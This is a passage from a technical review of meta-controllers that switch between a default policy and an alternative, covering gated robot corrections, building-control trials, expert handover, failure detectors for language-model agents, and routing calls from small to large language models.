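The comparison on recorded expert runs better isolates the effect of the gates, though it measures only agreement with the expert's commands. Keeping the gripper correction always on made the gripper error about five times as large. Keeping the movement correction always on reduced the overall error by 9 percent, because it improved alignment more than it worsened the approach to the object. By this measure, only the gripper gate helped. TacPilot also performed four tasks on a real robot, but the paper gives no success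 rates for them.

#### Comparisons with and without a gate

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) provides the clearest test on real equipment, using a gate to choose between a frozen policy and a fine-tuned one. The real-robot figures, which appear to be failure rates, are 11.15 percent for the frozen policy, 18.05 percent for a policy fine-tuned on randomly collected data, and 8.53 percent with a gate choosing between these two. The fine-tuned policy was worse than the frozen one overall, but still useful in some situations. On one set of four simulated tasks, however, the fine-tuned policy acted throughout, so the improvement came entirely from training.

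A gate can also respond to reward over time. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues, 2026) corrects a frozen walking policy after a fault, such as weakened motors. A meta-controller increases the correction's influence when average reward has stayed well below its best level, and otherwise lets it fade. With weakened motors, a simulated runner scored 3,612 with the frozen policy, 5,843 with corrections but no meta-controller, and 7,239 with both. For two other faults, the meta-controller's contribution was small compared with the variation between runs.

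#### A penalty or a hard bound

A correction can also do harm if it is too large. *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared a penalty on the squared size of a correction with a hard bound on its size. The researchers trained correctors on 112 simulated tasks and tested them on 18 others, where the frozen policy succeeded in 23.3 percent of runs. Two versions with the penalty raised this to 57.6 and 53.7 percent, and a version with the bound raised it to 50 percent.

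They also matched each run with a run of the frozen policy from the same starting position. The frozen policy succeeded and the corrected one failed in 6.2 and 4.9 percent of pairs for the two penalised versions, and in 10.2 percent for the bounded version. Chance explains some of these failures, since repeating the frozen policy gave a figure of 2 percent. On the five tasks that the frozen policy solved at least half the time, the penalised versions gained 15 to 18 percentage points, while the bounded version lost 2.

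A bound allows any correction up to its limit without penalty, while under a penalty a larger correction is worthwhile only if it earns enough extra reward to offset the penalty. The versions also differed in other training choices, so the comparison doesn't isolate this difference. But another result also suggests that the corrections were too large. Halving every correction after training, with no gate, raised success in all three versions, by 8.9 points in the bounded one and by 3.4 and 4.4 points in the others.

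### Use in real buildings

Heating and cooling systems are a natural place to add a learned controller because nearly all of them already have a simple one, but field tests have been uncommon. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review, cites an earlier survey in which only 11 percent of studies of reinforcement learning for buildings had tested it in a real building. The review also describes a two-month trial in which a learned controller kept indoor temperatures 68 percent closer to target than the best rule-based controller, without using more energy.

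In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), a learned controller ran the heating of an occupied house for a month by changing only the thermostat's target temperature. Compared with a constant target, it saved 20.9 percent of the heat pump's energy (95 percent confidence interval 2.6 to 38.3 percent). Model predictive control saved 18.1 percent in another month, so the trial doesn't show that either was better. In both trials the learned controller ran throughout, with no meta-controller to switch control back and forth.

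*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system closer to the ones above. It controls the cooling valves in hotels and is running on 104 units in what the paper also calls shadow mode, which here means that it logs the learner's advice but never carries it out. A unit can move to active control after at least five hours, if the predicted violation rate is below 40 percent, or if an operator promotes it. It moves back automatically if the measured violation rate reaches 60 percent. Fixed rules also prevent any valve from moving by more than 10 percentage points in five minutes.

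The learner updates itself every night, with a penalty for deviating from the currently deployed policy. The penalty keeps each night's change small, but it doesn't limit the total drift over many nights, because each successful update changes the deployed policy, which is also the default.

Ali and colleagues replayed sixty days of records and concluded that the learner is fit to take control, but that only an active trial can show whether it is better than the existing controller. The records contain the temperatures that followed the existing controller's valve settings, but not those that would have followed the learner's. Gassert and Althoff's version of shadow mode avoids this limitation by letting the learner act during training, but this exposes the machine to the learner's mistakes.

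## Deciding when a running agent needs help or correction

The learned controllers above trained alongside the policies they corrected. An agent working on an unfamiliar task may need outside help, such as an expert who takes over, advice from another model, or a message that points out a mistake. The agent's own policy is then the default, and each intervention is an override. The threshold rule weighs the benefit of help against its cost, but many systems override whenever the agent is uncertain, because uncertainty is easy to measure. However, uncertainty only indicates how well the agent would do alone, and the benefit also depends on how well it would do with help.

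### Yielding to an unfamiliar expert

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) presents YRC-Bench, a set of test problems named after the choice to "yield or request control". At each step, a meta-controller lets either a "novice" agent or an expert act. The novice has mastered its training tasks but struggles with the test tasks, which are harder or contain unfamiliar objects. The expert does well on the test tasks, but the designer has no access to it during training and never sees how it makes its decisions.

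When the expert acts, the reward for that step is

R(s, a) − αR̄,

where R̄ is the expert's average reward per step on the test tasks and α, between 0 and 1, sets the price. Suppose the expert earns 10 points in 50 steps, so R̄ is 0.2. At α = 0.5, each expert step costs 0.1, and leaving the whole task to the expert yields 10 − 5 = 5 points. That beats a novice who would score 4 alone, but not one who would score 6. At α = 1, full delegation yields about zero. Danesh and colleagues test each meta-controller at several prices and combine the results into one score, the area under the curve of reward against α.

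They compared three main approaches:

- **Uncertainty thresholds** call the expert when the novice has no clear favourite among its actions, for example when its two most likely actions have similar probabilities.
- **Out-of-distribution detection** calls the expert when the situation looks unlike the training data. The detector, Deep SVDD, learns a compact region that contains the training examples and measures how far a new one lies from its centre.
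- **Reinforcement learning** trains the meta-controller with PPO. In these experiments it could use the expert and the test tasks, so it served as an oracle for comparison and not as a solution.

The first two approaches need a threshold, which the designer has to set without the expert. Danesh and colleagues choose it by simulating the test on the training tasks, with the novice in place of the expert and a less-trained copy in place of the novice. They keep the threshold that does best. The simulation is realistic only if the weaker copy does about as badly on the training tasks as the novice will on the test tasks, so the designer needs a rough estimate of the novice's test score. The researchers excluded environments where they could not get even a loose match.

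The remaining 19 environments were grid mazes, video games and simulated robot-arm tasks. No method came first in more than three of them. Calling the expert at random, with a probability chosen in the rehearsal, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Uncertainty thresholds significantly outperformed out-of-distribution detection in 10 of the 19.

The simple methods came close to the oracle in only three environments. In all five robot-arm tasks, even the weakest version of the oracle beat them. The gap was smallest in the task where the oracle scored 0.83 and the simple methods scored 0.73. In the other four tasks, the oracle scored at least 21 to 40 percent higher.

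To find the cause, Danesh and colleagues replaced the rehearsal with a perfect forecast of test performance, but this made little difference in most environments. Using the oracle's candidate policies instead brought large gains in 10 of the 19 environments. They conclude that threshold rules are too simple. However, the oracle's candidates had also trained with the real expert, so some of the gap comes from information that no practical method would have. The oracle also did better in 15 environments when it received the raw observations as well as the novice's internal signals, so the novice's uncertainty leaves out much of the information the decision requires.

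### Asking for advice and acting on it

When an agent asks for advice, the answer may only confirm what it was going to do. *When to ASK* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) separately measures how often an agent asks and how often the answer changes its action. The agent uses a policy trained with PPO to cross a frozen lake, represented as a grid with holes in it. At each step, the system runs the policy network 100 times with random parts switched off. If the resulting action probabilities are too spread out or vary too much between runs, the system asks a language model, whose prompt includes the agent's intended move.

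The table shows the results on 8×8 grids with unfamiliar hole positions. Model size is in billions of parameters.

| Language model | Steps on which the agent asked | Rate of changed actions | Reached the goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 59.2% | 0.1% | 79% |
| 1.5 | 36.6% | 0% | 79% |
| 3 | 14.7% | 6.6% | 71% |
| 7 | 15.0% | 2.9% | 79% |
| 14 | 4.3% | 3.2% | 77% |
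| 32 | 43.0% | 0% | 79% |
| 72 | 28.6% | 0.5% | 79% |

Consulting the model often did no harm when its choices almost always matched the agent's. The 3-billion-parameter model changed the most actions and had the worst result. With 100 episodes per model, the drop from 79 to 71 successes could be chance, but the average episode also lengthened from 12.5 to 18.1 steps.

Frequent overrides can improve play when the advice is good, but the override rate does not measure the quality of the advice. When Monteiro and colleagues moved an agent trained on 8×8 grids to 4×4 grids, it never reached the goal alone. With advice from the 32-billion-parameter model, it succeeded in 95 percent of episodes, and the model changed 46 percent of its actions. The 72-billion-parameter model did equally well while changing 64 percent, but the 3-billion-parameter model changed 65 percent and the agent never succeeded.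 These results do not support using uncertainty as a trigger, because the agent's uncertainty was above the threshold on every step, so it always asked for advice.

### When a detector is worth using

Suppose a detector watches an agent and triggers a correction when it expects the run to fail. Let p be the share of runs that would fail without correction. The detector flags a share h of these (its hit rate) and a share f of the runs that would have succeeded (its false-alarm rate). A correction brings an average benefit B in a failing run, does average harm H in a successful one, and costs c in either case. The average gain per run is

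p·h·(B − c) − (1 − p)·f·(H + c).

If B is greater than c, the detector is worth using when

h / f > [(1 − p) / p] × [(H + c) / (B − c)].

For example, suppose success is worth 10 points. A correction rescues 40 percent of failing runs and ruins 20 percent of successful ones, so B = 4 and H = 2. Each correction costs 0.5 points, and the detector has a hit rate of 70 percent and a false-alarm rate of 20 percent. If 30 of 100 runs would fail, the detector correctly flags 21 of them, for a gain of 21 × (4 − 0.5) = 73.5 points. It also flags 14 of the 70 runs that would succeed, for a loss of 14 × (2 + 0.5) = 35 points. The net gain is 38.5 points.

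With the same detector and different failure rates, the net gain per 100 runs changes as follows:

| Runs that would fail | This detector | Correct every run | Perfect detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | −20.5 | −190 | 35 |
| 30% | 38.5 | −70 | 105 |
| 50% | 97.5 | 50 | 175 |

The detector breaks even at a failure rate of about 17 percent and does more harm than good if the agent improves beyond that point. If the detector gives a reliable probability of failure for each run, the best rule is to correct the agent whenever that probability exceeds (H + c)/(B + H), which is about 42 percent here.

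*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler version of this formula and shows that intervening can badly hurt an agent's performance even when the detector is accurate. Given a failing run and a successful one, the paper's detector rated the failing run as riskier about 94 percent of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a set of questions that require several facts, undoing actions cut the success rate of the agent MiniMax-M2.1 from 64 to 38 percent, while GLM-4.7 stayed at about 70 percent.

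Most of the harm came from the interruption itself. A third agent, Qwen-3-8B, answered 57 percent of the questions correctly when left alone, 51 percent with the detector, and 49 percent when interrupted equally often but at random. Nearly all the harm occurred in the first two steps, when the agent was about to succeed. Knowing exactly which runs would fail would have raised success by only 4 to 8 percentage points, because corrections rescued few of those runs.

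Corrections did help on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, where Qwen-3-8B nearly always failed. In a trial on 50 tasks, 89 percent of runs failed. Corrections rescued 12 percent of those runs but ruined 56 percent of the successful ones. From these rates, the predicted gain is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points. In the full test, warnings raised success by 2.8 points. Vasudev and colleagues recommend such a trial before any deployment, though the estimate of harm in this trial rests on very few successful runs.

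A detector can also look accurate only because it identifies difficult tasks. It may not be able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, and restarting may fail because the task is still difficult. Two studies, *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) and *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), therefore compare successful and failed runs of the same task. The second also recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure.

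### The same risk can call for different actions

The calculation above uses one average benefit for all failing runs, but help can save some of them and comes too late for others. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured this on ALFWorld by returning to the same point in a run and trying three options: letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert, or quitting. When the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46 percent of cases and quitting in 48 percent. These cases were mixed together along the risk scale, so no risk threshold could separate them.

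Zhang and colleagues trained two predictors with the same inputs and learning method, one on whether the agent would fail and the other on the result of handing over. The average loss compared with the best option was 0.51 for the first and 0.09 for the second. Rescaling the scores to make the predicted probabilities more accurate did not help, because it left the runs in the same order.

They then took a controller trained on the results of handovers and tested it on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the stronger model that could take over. Success earned 1 point, failure lost 1 and quitting earned 0. Each handover subtracted 0.05 points and each step 0.01.

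| Rule for handing over | Runs handed over | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High risk of failure | 48% | 37% |
| Learned value of each option | 35% | 45% |
| Always | 100% | 40% |

The learned controller succeeded more often with fewer handovers. It could also quit, and the experiment does not show how much of its advantage came from better decisions about when to quit. After subtracting costs, it scored only 0.03 points more than quitting every task at the start. The benefit was small on two sets of reasoning problems, where the only help available was having the same model check its own answer.

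### Steering language-model agents

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, ran a much larger version of this experiment. They took 1,864 runs by two language-model agents and, separately for each step except the last, inserted one message and let the agent finish. The message was the agent's reflection on its progress, a critic's feedback, a stronger model's choice of next action, or advice based on past failures. This produced about 82,000 alternative endings.

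Interventions could only harm runs that would have succeeded without them. On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, a message at a random step lowered the success rate of these runs by up to 14 percentage points for the agent Gemma and 32 for Qwen. The agents' uncertainty predicted moderately well which runs would fail, but it was nearly useless for finding the best step to intervene. In runs that could be rescued, interventions helped most in the middle, but the first mistake, as judged afterwards, usually came in the last third.

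VoS (Value of Steering) learns from these endings to estimate how much a message would change the final score at each step, using 14 measures of uncertainty. It intervenes at most once, only if the estimated gain exceeds a threshold, and always sends the advice based on past failures. The threshold is set by a *harm budget*, a cap on the share of successful runs that VoS may disturb. With a budget of 10 percent, for example, VoS sets the threshold so that only a tenth of the successful training runs would trigger it. VoS chooses a budget between 5 and 30 percent according to the score on the training runs, but the share of successful runs it disturbs can exceed the budget on new runs.

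VoS can intervene while the agent is working or go back to an earlier step after the agent has finished. Scores are out of 100, and WebShop is a simulated online shop.

| Tasks | Agent | Agent alone | Intervention during the run | Going back afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AppWorld | Gemma | 69.0 | 73.6 | 73.4 |
| AppWorld | Qwen | 65.5 | 66.6 | 66.5 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma | 74.5 | 82.6 | 85.2 |
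| ALFWorld | Qwen | 52.5 | 71.1 | 78.4 |
| WebShop | Gemma | 66.7 | 72.6 | 72.3 |
| WebShop | Qwen | 62.5 | 65.6 | 67.1 |

The average gain was 7.8 points. Steering every run once would have lowered Qwen's AppWorld score by 9.9 points, and raising the harm budget to 100 percent reduced VoS's gain in nine of the twelve settings. Part of the gain comes from the second attempt rather than the advice. Li and colleagues measured this by restarting runs from the same step without a message. After they subtracted the effect of restarting, Qwen's largest gain on ALFWorld fell from 25.9 to 17.3 points, and its gain on AppWorld during the run disappeared.

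Most of the extra work came from what the agent did after receiving the advice. The paper's AppWorld figures imply that each intervention had a total cost of about nine agent steps for Gemma and twelve for Qwen, including less than one for writing the advice. With Gemma on AppWorld, VoS scored higher than all five earlier methods at less than a third of their cost.

### Why repeated overrides mislead the estimates

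VoS learned from the effects of single interventions and was mostly tested with them too. A meta-controller that can step in at every turn has a harder problem. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found this in *Agents' Last Doubt*, which studied agents that use software tools for a user. At 1,036 points in such runs, they copied the situation and forced the agent's next turn to be one of up to four types: ask the user, look something up, make a reversible change, or make an irreversible one. The agent then finished the task alone. Each option's value was its task success minus penalties for the interaction and for any *critical error*, an irreversible action taken without authorisation.

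A controller called SURE-Act learned to predict these values and pick the best type of action. When it controlled every turn, it overrode the agent at 93 percent of decision points, and the overall score fell by 7.1 points on a 100-point scale.

The values the controller had learned estimate only what happens after one forced turn if the agent then acts alone. Suppose an agent has ten turns for a task that needs six. One unnecessary search does no harm, because the agent still has enough turns left. But if the controller slightly overestimates the value of searching, it may choose a search on every turn, and the fifth search makes the task impossible. The training data contain no examples of this failure, because they come from the agent's own runs, which never include four wasted turns in a row.

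A controller that picks the best option each turn can override an agent repeatedly and never do worse than the agent alone, provided its estimates are exact in every situation and it can always leave the agent alone. This is a standard result in reinforcement learning called policy improvement. But SURE-Act's four options do not include leaving the agent alone, and its estimates are far from exact. When Liu and colleagues repeated the measurements, the best option changed at 345 of 725 points. The chess study's human-only estimates also became less useful as overrides increased.

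Liu and colleagues added a simple rule for handing control back. When the controller proposes the same type of action three times in a row, the agent takes over before the third and keeps control until the end. With this rule, the override rate fell to 23 percent and the score rose 3.4 points above that of the agent alone. A separate test varied the number of identical proposals needed:

| Identical proposals | Override rate, familiar tasks | Change in score | Override rate, new tasks | Change in score |
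| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 9% | +3.8 | 10% | +3.6 |
| 3 | 19% | +3.6 | 20% | +2.3 |
| 4 | 31% | +3.5 | 32% | +0.4 |
| 5 | 44% | +1.2 | 42% | −0.7 |

Handing control back sooner worked better, especially on new kinds of task. The learned choice of action may matter less than how soon control is handed back. A schedule that intervened about as often but always used the same type of action gained 0.8 points, compared with 2.8 for SURE-Act in the same test, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the gains over the agent alone are also uncertain once the analysis allows for variation between kinds of task.

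Although scores rose with SURE-Act, critical errors also became more common, by 2.2 percentage points on the familiar tasks. In Li and colleagues' tests, VoS and the earlier methods could intervene up to five times per run. Every method that improved results achieved at least 70 percent of its best gain with the first intervention.

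## Calling a larger model or a planner only when needed

When the alternative policy is a larger neural network or a planner, the deviation cost represents computation. The default needs little computation and is often good enough, while the alternative is better but uses more energy, money or time. Computation is easy to measure, but the designer still has to decide how much task reward a unit of it is worth.

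### A small and a large control network

An early version of this design comes from robotics, where running a large network drains the battery. Chang, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing the Deployment-Time Inference Control Costs of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a small "master" network to choose between a small and a large control network. It chooses once every five steps, and its reward for those steps is the task reward minus 5λc. Here c is the number of arithmetic operations the chosen network needs per step, divided by the number the small network needs, and λ scales the penalty. In a task where a simulated robot has to stand up, c is 18.1 for the large network and λ is 0.01, so the penalty per step is 0.17 points higher for the large network than for the small one.

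| Task | Small network alone | Large network alone | Master network | Use of large network | Operations saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standing up | 330 | 978 | 967 | 5.7% | 82.3% |
| Swimming | 35.5 | 84.1 | 108.8 | 54.9% | 44.6% |
| Walking on four legs | 1,690 | 3,927 | 3,565 | 53.9% | 39.3% |
| Spinning an object | 33 | 978 | 871 | 55.2% | 37.5% |

The standing robot used the large network to get up and the small one to keep its balance. The swimmer used the large network for strokes and mostly the small one while drifting between them. Chang and colleagues also trained a single medium-sized network that needed about as many operations as the switching system's average. It scored lower than the switching system in all six tasks, though sometimes only slightly. They had to set the penalty for using the large network separately for each task, and chose values from 0.0001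 to 0.1.

### Learning when to plan

*When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2026) avoids having to set a penalty for computing in units of reward. In its tasks the agent must reach a goal as quickly as possible, so time spent computing and time spent acting both count against it.

The default is a reactive policy, a set of four neural networks trained to imitate a planner on only half of the tasks. The alternative is the planner itself, which has a perfect model of the environment. It produces a k-step plan, which the agent carries out in full without reconsidering. Each reactive step has a reward of −1, and a k-step plan has a reward of −αk − k, where α is the planning time per step. If α is 0.5, a ten-step plan takes 15 units of time, so it is worthwhile if the reactive policy would need more than 15 steps to get equally far.

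The meta-controller receives the reactive policy's uncertainty, the distance to the goal and its own previous choice for each of the last four decisions. It does not observe the environment directly, because it would then have to assess unfamiliar situations itself. It can leave the next step to the reactive policy or request a short, medium or long plan.

The table shows the average time to the goal, including planning.

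| Task | Meta-controller | Always reactive | Best fixed plan length | Decisions left to reactive policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pushing boxes | 24.3 | 133.0 | 44.7 | 44% |
| Finding a key and unlocking a door | 25.1 | 135.2 | 27.2 | 24% |
| Moving a robot arm past obstacles | 12.2 | 132.4 | 30.0 | 77% |
| Maze | 19.3 | 56.2 | 24.5 | 51% |
| Continuous navigation | 39.6 | 140.8 | 41.2 | 20% |

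Because the last column counts decisions and one plan covers many steps, the planner controls a larger share of the steps than the column shows. The gain over a fixed plan length was large in two tasks and small in two others.

Without the uncertainty score, the average time over all tasks rose from 24.1 to 36.8, mostly because of the box-pushing task, where a wrong push can be impossible to undo. Without the record of earlier decisions, it rose to 43.5. The meta-controller apparently needs information about the agent's progress, which a single uncertainty score does not provide.

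When Labiosa and Hanna raised α from 0.1 to 5, the agent planned less often, but the proportions of short, medium and long plans stayed about the same. This is probably because the planning time per step is α for every length, so a higher α does not make long plans worse relative to short ones.

In three of the tasks, they also kept training the reactive policy on the planner's plans. The meta-controller called the planner in unfamiliar situations, which produced training data for those situations. As the reactive policy improved, the meta-controller stopped calling the planner altogether.

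### LONDI: a charge for each call to a larger language model

*All Language Models Large and Small* (Chen, Du and Mguni, 2024) applies the learned switch from LICRA, the impulse-control system, to a pair of language models. Its system, LONDI, keeps both models fixed and trains only the switch. The default model has 77 million parameters and the alternative has 783 million, both tiny by current standards. Each activation of the large model incurs a fixed penalty, and the usual threshold rule applies.

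LONDI was tested on ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of a house in which an agent does science tasks. On a task that involves identifying the longest-lived and then the shortest-lived animal, the small model alone scored 43.2 and the large one 77.6. LONDI scored 76.5 at a charge of 0.1, 73.3 at 0.2, 49.6 at 0.3 and 43.3 at 0.4. Most of the benefit disappeared between 0.2 and 0.3, and the only way to find that point was to try different charges.

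A budget gave finer control on the same task:

| Budget of calls | Calls per run | Score | GPU use, relative to large model only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (small model only) | 0 | 43.3 | 78% |
| 1 | 0.83 | 65.7 | 83% |
| 2 | 1.72 | 70.6 | 85% |
| 3 | 2.82 | 72.3 | 88% |
| 4 | 3.96 | 75.3 | 91% |
| 5 | 4.87 | 76.5 | 95% |
| Large model only | 5 | 77.6 | 100% |

The first call closes about two-thirds of the gap between the models, and later calls add much less. A budget of two calls cuts their number by about two-thirds but GPU use by only 15 percent, because the small model alone uses 78 percent as much as the large one.

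The timing of calls to the large model matters as well as their number. Chen and colleagues gave several systems half as many calls as the large model would make by itself. Across a set of ScienceWorld tasks, LONDI scored 0.72 out of 1, and a switch that called at random scored 0.44. SwiftSage, a set of hand-written rules, came close with 0.68. But those rules were written for ScienceWorld, and in another text-based environment, BabyAI-Text, SwiftSage scored 0.43 and LONDI scored 0.87. LONDI's switch also needs training in each new environment.

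The switch also adjusts to the quality of the default. On a circuit-building task, longer training raised the small model's own score from 9 to 30. LONDI then made 30 percent as many calls as the large model alone, down from 50 percent, and its score rose from 52 to 56.

### RelayLLM: borrowing a few words

LONDI hands over a whole action at a time. A language model that is solving a mathematics problem writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and it may need help with only a few of them. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RelayLLM*, trained a small model to ask for help in the middle of its own answer, so that it serves as both default policy and meta-controller. An answer develops as follows:

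1. The small model writes until it produces a call command, which includes a number of tokens, n.
2. The large model receives the question and the text so far, with the commands removed, and writes the next n tokens.
3. The small model carries on from there and can call again later.

#### Two stages of training

A small model does not produce such commands by itself, so training starts with a warm-up. The researchers inserted call commands, with lengths from 1 to several thousand tokens, at random points in the small model's own answers and trained the model to imitate the result. This teaches it the form of a command, but not when to use one.

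The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The system produces eight answers to each question, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. The researchers kept only questions that the large model solved in at least five of ten attempts, since calling it on questions it can't answer is a waste.

The simplest reward they tried is 1 for a correct answer minus ρ, the share of tokens that the large model wrote. Their main version depends on how the group of eight did:

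| Result within the group | Correct without a call | Correct with a call | Wrong without a call | Wrong with a call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one correct answer without a call | 1.5 | 1 − ρ | 0 | 0 |
| Correct answers only with a call | – | 1 − ρ | −1 | not specified |
| No correct answer | – | – | 0 | ρ |

If the small model can solve the question alone, even a short call to the large model loses at least half a point, so the bonus acts as a fixed penalty on top of the proportional one. If the small model can solve the question only with help, guessing without help is penalised. If no attempt succeeds, the deviation cost changes sign, and the small model's reward increases with how much it lets the large model write, which is meant to keep it trying.

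#### Accuracy and share of tokens

The large model has 8 billion parameters and scored 54.1 percent on average over six mathematics benchmarks. The small models have 0.6 and 1.7 billion.

| System | Accuracy, 0.6B | Large model's share of tokens | Accuracy, 1.7B | Large model's share of tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small model, untrained | 27.2% | 0 | 42.5% | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning without calls | 29.9% | 0 | 44.1% | 0 |
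| CITER, a separate controller that scores every token | 30.8% | 0.98% | 46.8% | 1.34% |
| RelayLLM, simple reward | 32.3% | 0.31% | 49.3% | 0.43% |
| RelayLLM, main reward | 33.0% | 0.77% | 49.5% | 1.07% |

The 1.7-billion-parameter model closed 60 percent of the gap with about 1 percent of its tokens coming from the large model. The simple reward did almost as well with less than half as many tokens from the large model, so the three-case reward adds little.

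Most of the gain comes from the calls themselves. When Huang and colleagues blocked the calls during testing, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy fell to about 44.2 percent, almost the same as with ordinary reinforcement learning. Some of that drop may have occurred because the model had learned to rely on help.

They also trained versions with parts of the method removed, or with a fixed length for every call:

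| Version (1.7B) | Accuracy | Large model's share of tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 49.52% | 1.07% |
| Without filtering the questions | 48.76% | 3.30% |
| Without the bonus for solving alone | 49.34% | 4.10% |
| Without the reward for calling when nothing works | 47.56% | 0.65% |
| Every call 20 tokens | 49.41% | 1.32% |
| Every call 100 tokens | 49.56% | 2.87% |
| Every call 500 tokens | 51.17% | 5.37% |

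Removing the bonus almost quadrupled the use of the large model without changing accuracy, so the fixed part of the penalty prevents calls that don't improve accuracy. Learning the length of each call hardly improved on always asking for 20 tokens. Calls of 500 tokens were the most accurate, giving 1.65 more correct answers per hundred, but they raised the large model's share by 4.3 percentage points. That gain outweighs the extra use only if the penalty is below about 0.38, and the simple reward sets it at 1.

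When the researchers replaced the 8-billion-parameter helper model with a 14-billion-parameter one after training, accuracy fell slightly. *FutureBridge* (2026) makes a related point about single tokens, which is that the small model cannot always continue successfully from the token the large model prefers.

The reward depends only on the final answer, so a call can be rewarded even when the reasoning that follows it is wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the problem is to find the sum of the squares of a list of positive integers that add up to 30, with 9 as the only mode and a median that is not in the list. The small model requests 300 tokens, continues from the large model's attempts and settles on 9, 9, 1, 3 and 8. This list is invalid because its median, 8, is in it. But its squares add up to 236, as do those of the correct list, 5, 7, 9 and 9, so training would reward this call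 in full.

### How few tokens would be enough

Du, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Token Cost?*, measured how much of a large model's text a smaller one could have written. They took correct answers from a model with 72 billion parameters and had a range of smaller models predict each token from the text before it. A token's "sufficient compute" is the compute used by the smallest model that predicts it correctly. A model with only 0.5 billion parameters predicted 92 to 95 percent of the tokens on two mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark. A larger model was therefore needed for at most 5 to 8 percent of the tokens, since different wording could also have led to a correct answer.

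These predictions all start from correct text. Du and colleagues also had the small model continue a correct answer from the middle by itself before the 72-billion-parameter model finished it. Accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points when the small model wrote one token, 2.2 when it wrote 16 and 9.4 when it wrote 64. At the measured rates, the small model would get three to five of 64 tokens wrong even with correct text before each one, and here it also has to continue from its own mistakes.

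One study estimated the benefit of calling the larger model at exactly the right times by telling a controller in advance which of that model's tokens the small model would match. It compared this controller with a common rule that uses the small model whenever its confidence in the next token reaches a threshold. The results are for 500 mathematics problems, and the times are projections from published speeds.

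| Controller | Accuracy | Time per answer | Computing, in trillions of operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small model only | 28.2% | 1.8 s | 0.7 |
| Confidence of at least 0.5 | 40.0% | 2.8 s | 86.6 |
| Confidence of at least 0.8 | 60.0% | 4.5 s | 99.5 |
| Confidence of at least 0.99 | 68.4% | 7.6 s | 100.4 |
| Advance knowledge | 69.6% | 5.1 s | 96.7 |
| Large model only | 69.2% | 19.0 s | 101.9 |

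No real system can have this advance knowledge, but the comparison shows that better placement could save a third of the time. How to improve placement is less clear. *Trajectory-Triggered Sparse Collaborative Decoding* (2026) found that uncertainty about individual tokens is barely better than chance at predicting whether the final answer will be wrong.

The last column also matters for any system that counts tokens. Even with perfect placement, total computation fell by only 5 percent, because the large model still has to read everything the small one wrote before it can add a word. The combination is faster only because the large model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one at a time. Lyu, Shi and colleagues (2026) criticise RelayLLM for this reason in *PyroDash*. Providers charge for the text a model reads as well as the text it writes, so many short calls can be expensive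 even if they add few tokens.

RelayLLM's share of 1.07 percent is well below 5 to 8 percent, but that range is not a minimum for RelayLLM's setup. Its small model has more than 0.5 billion parameters and had extra training, and it needs only a correct answer, not the large model's exact words. RelayLLM is also well short of the large model's accuracy, which the controller with advance knowledge matched. Even the version with 500-token calls, which used 5.4 percent, closed only three-quarters of the gap. LONDI and the planning system count calls and decisions instead of tokens, so their results can't be compared with these percentages.

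### Never calling and always calling

If the charge is too high, the default does almost everything, as in LONDI at a charge of 0.4. In PyroDash, a small model can hand over once per question to a large model, which then finishes the answer. The reward is 1 for a correct answer minus λ times the cost, where a cost of 1 is the price of using the large model from the start. At λ = 0.6, a handover that costs 1 is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by at least 60 percentage points, so the small model handed over only about 12 questions in a thousand. Accuracy was 54.6 percent, against 57.7 percent for the large model alone, at under 4 percent of the large model's cost. At λ = 0.05, the required improvement is only 5 points. Accuracy rose to 64.0 percent, better than the large model alone, but the cost was only 20 percent lower than the large model's.

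Without a penalty for calling the larger model or planner, a system tends to call it all the time. When Chang and colleagues removed the penalty, use of the large network rose from 65 to 99.5 percent in the swimming task and from 20 to 100 percent in the standing task, though it fell slightly in a task where a robot arm picks up an object. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, describes the same tendency in systems that choose a language model for each question. As their budget grows, many choose the most expensive model even where a cheaper one would do.

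Removing the charge can even lower the task reward. The swimmer's score fell from 99 to 72, although scores varied a lot between runs. In *Response-Informed Value Estimation for Cost-Aware Multi-Turn LLM Routing* (2026), a system that picks a model at each turn of a task became less accurate without its charge, and 3.2 times as expensive. These losses must come from errors in learning, because a perfect learner could always repeat the choices it made under the charge. A small charge seems to protect against some of these errors, as Harb and colleagues argued for their switching cost.

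Always making the same choice is sometimes correct. In *RouterWorld* (2026), several controllers settled on the largest model for tasks with many steps. That model planned better and so needed fewer steps, which made it both the most accurate and the fastest overall. Labiosa and Hanna's agent also correctly stopped planning once its reactive policy had learned enough.

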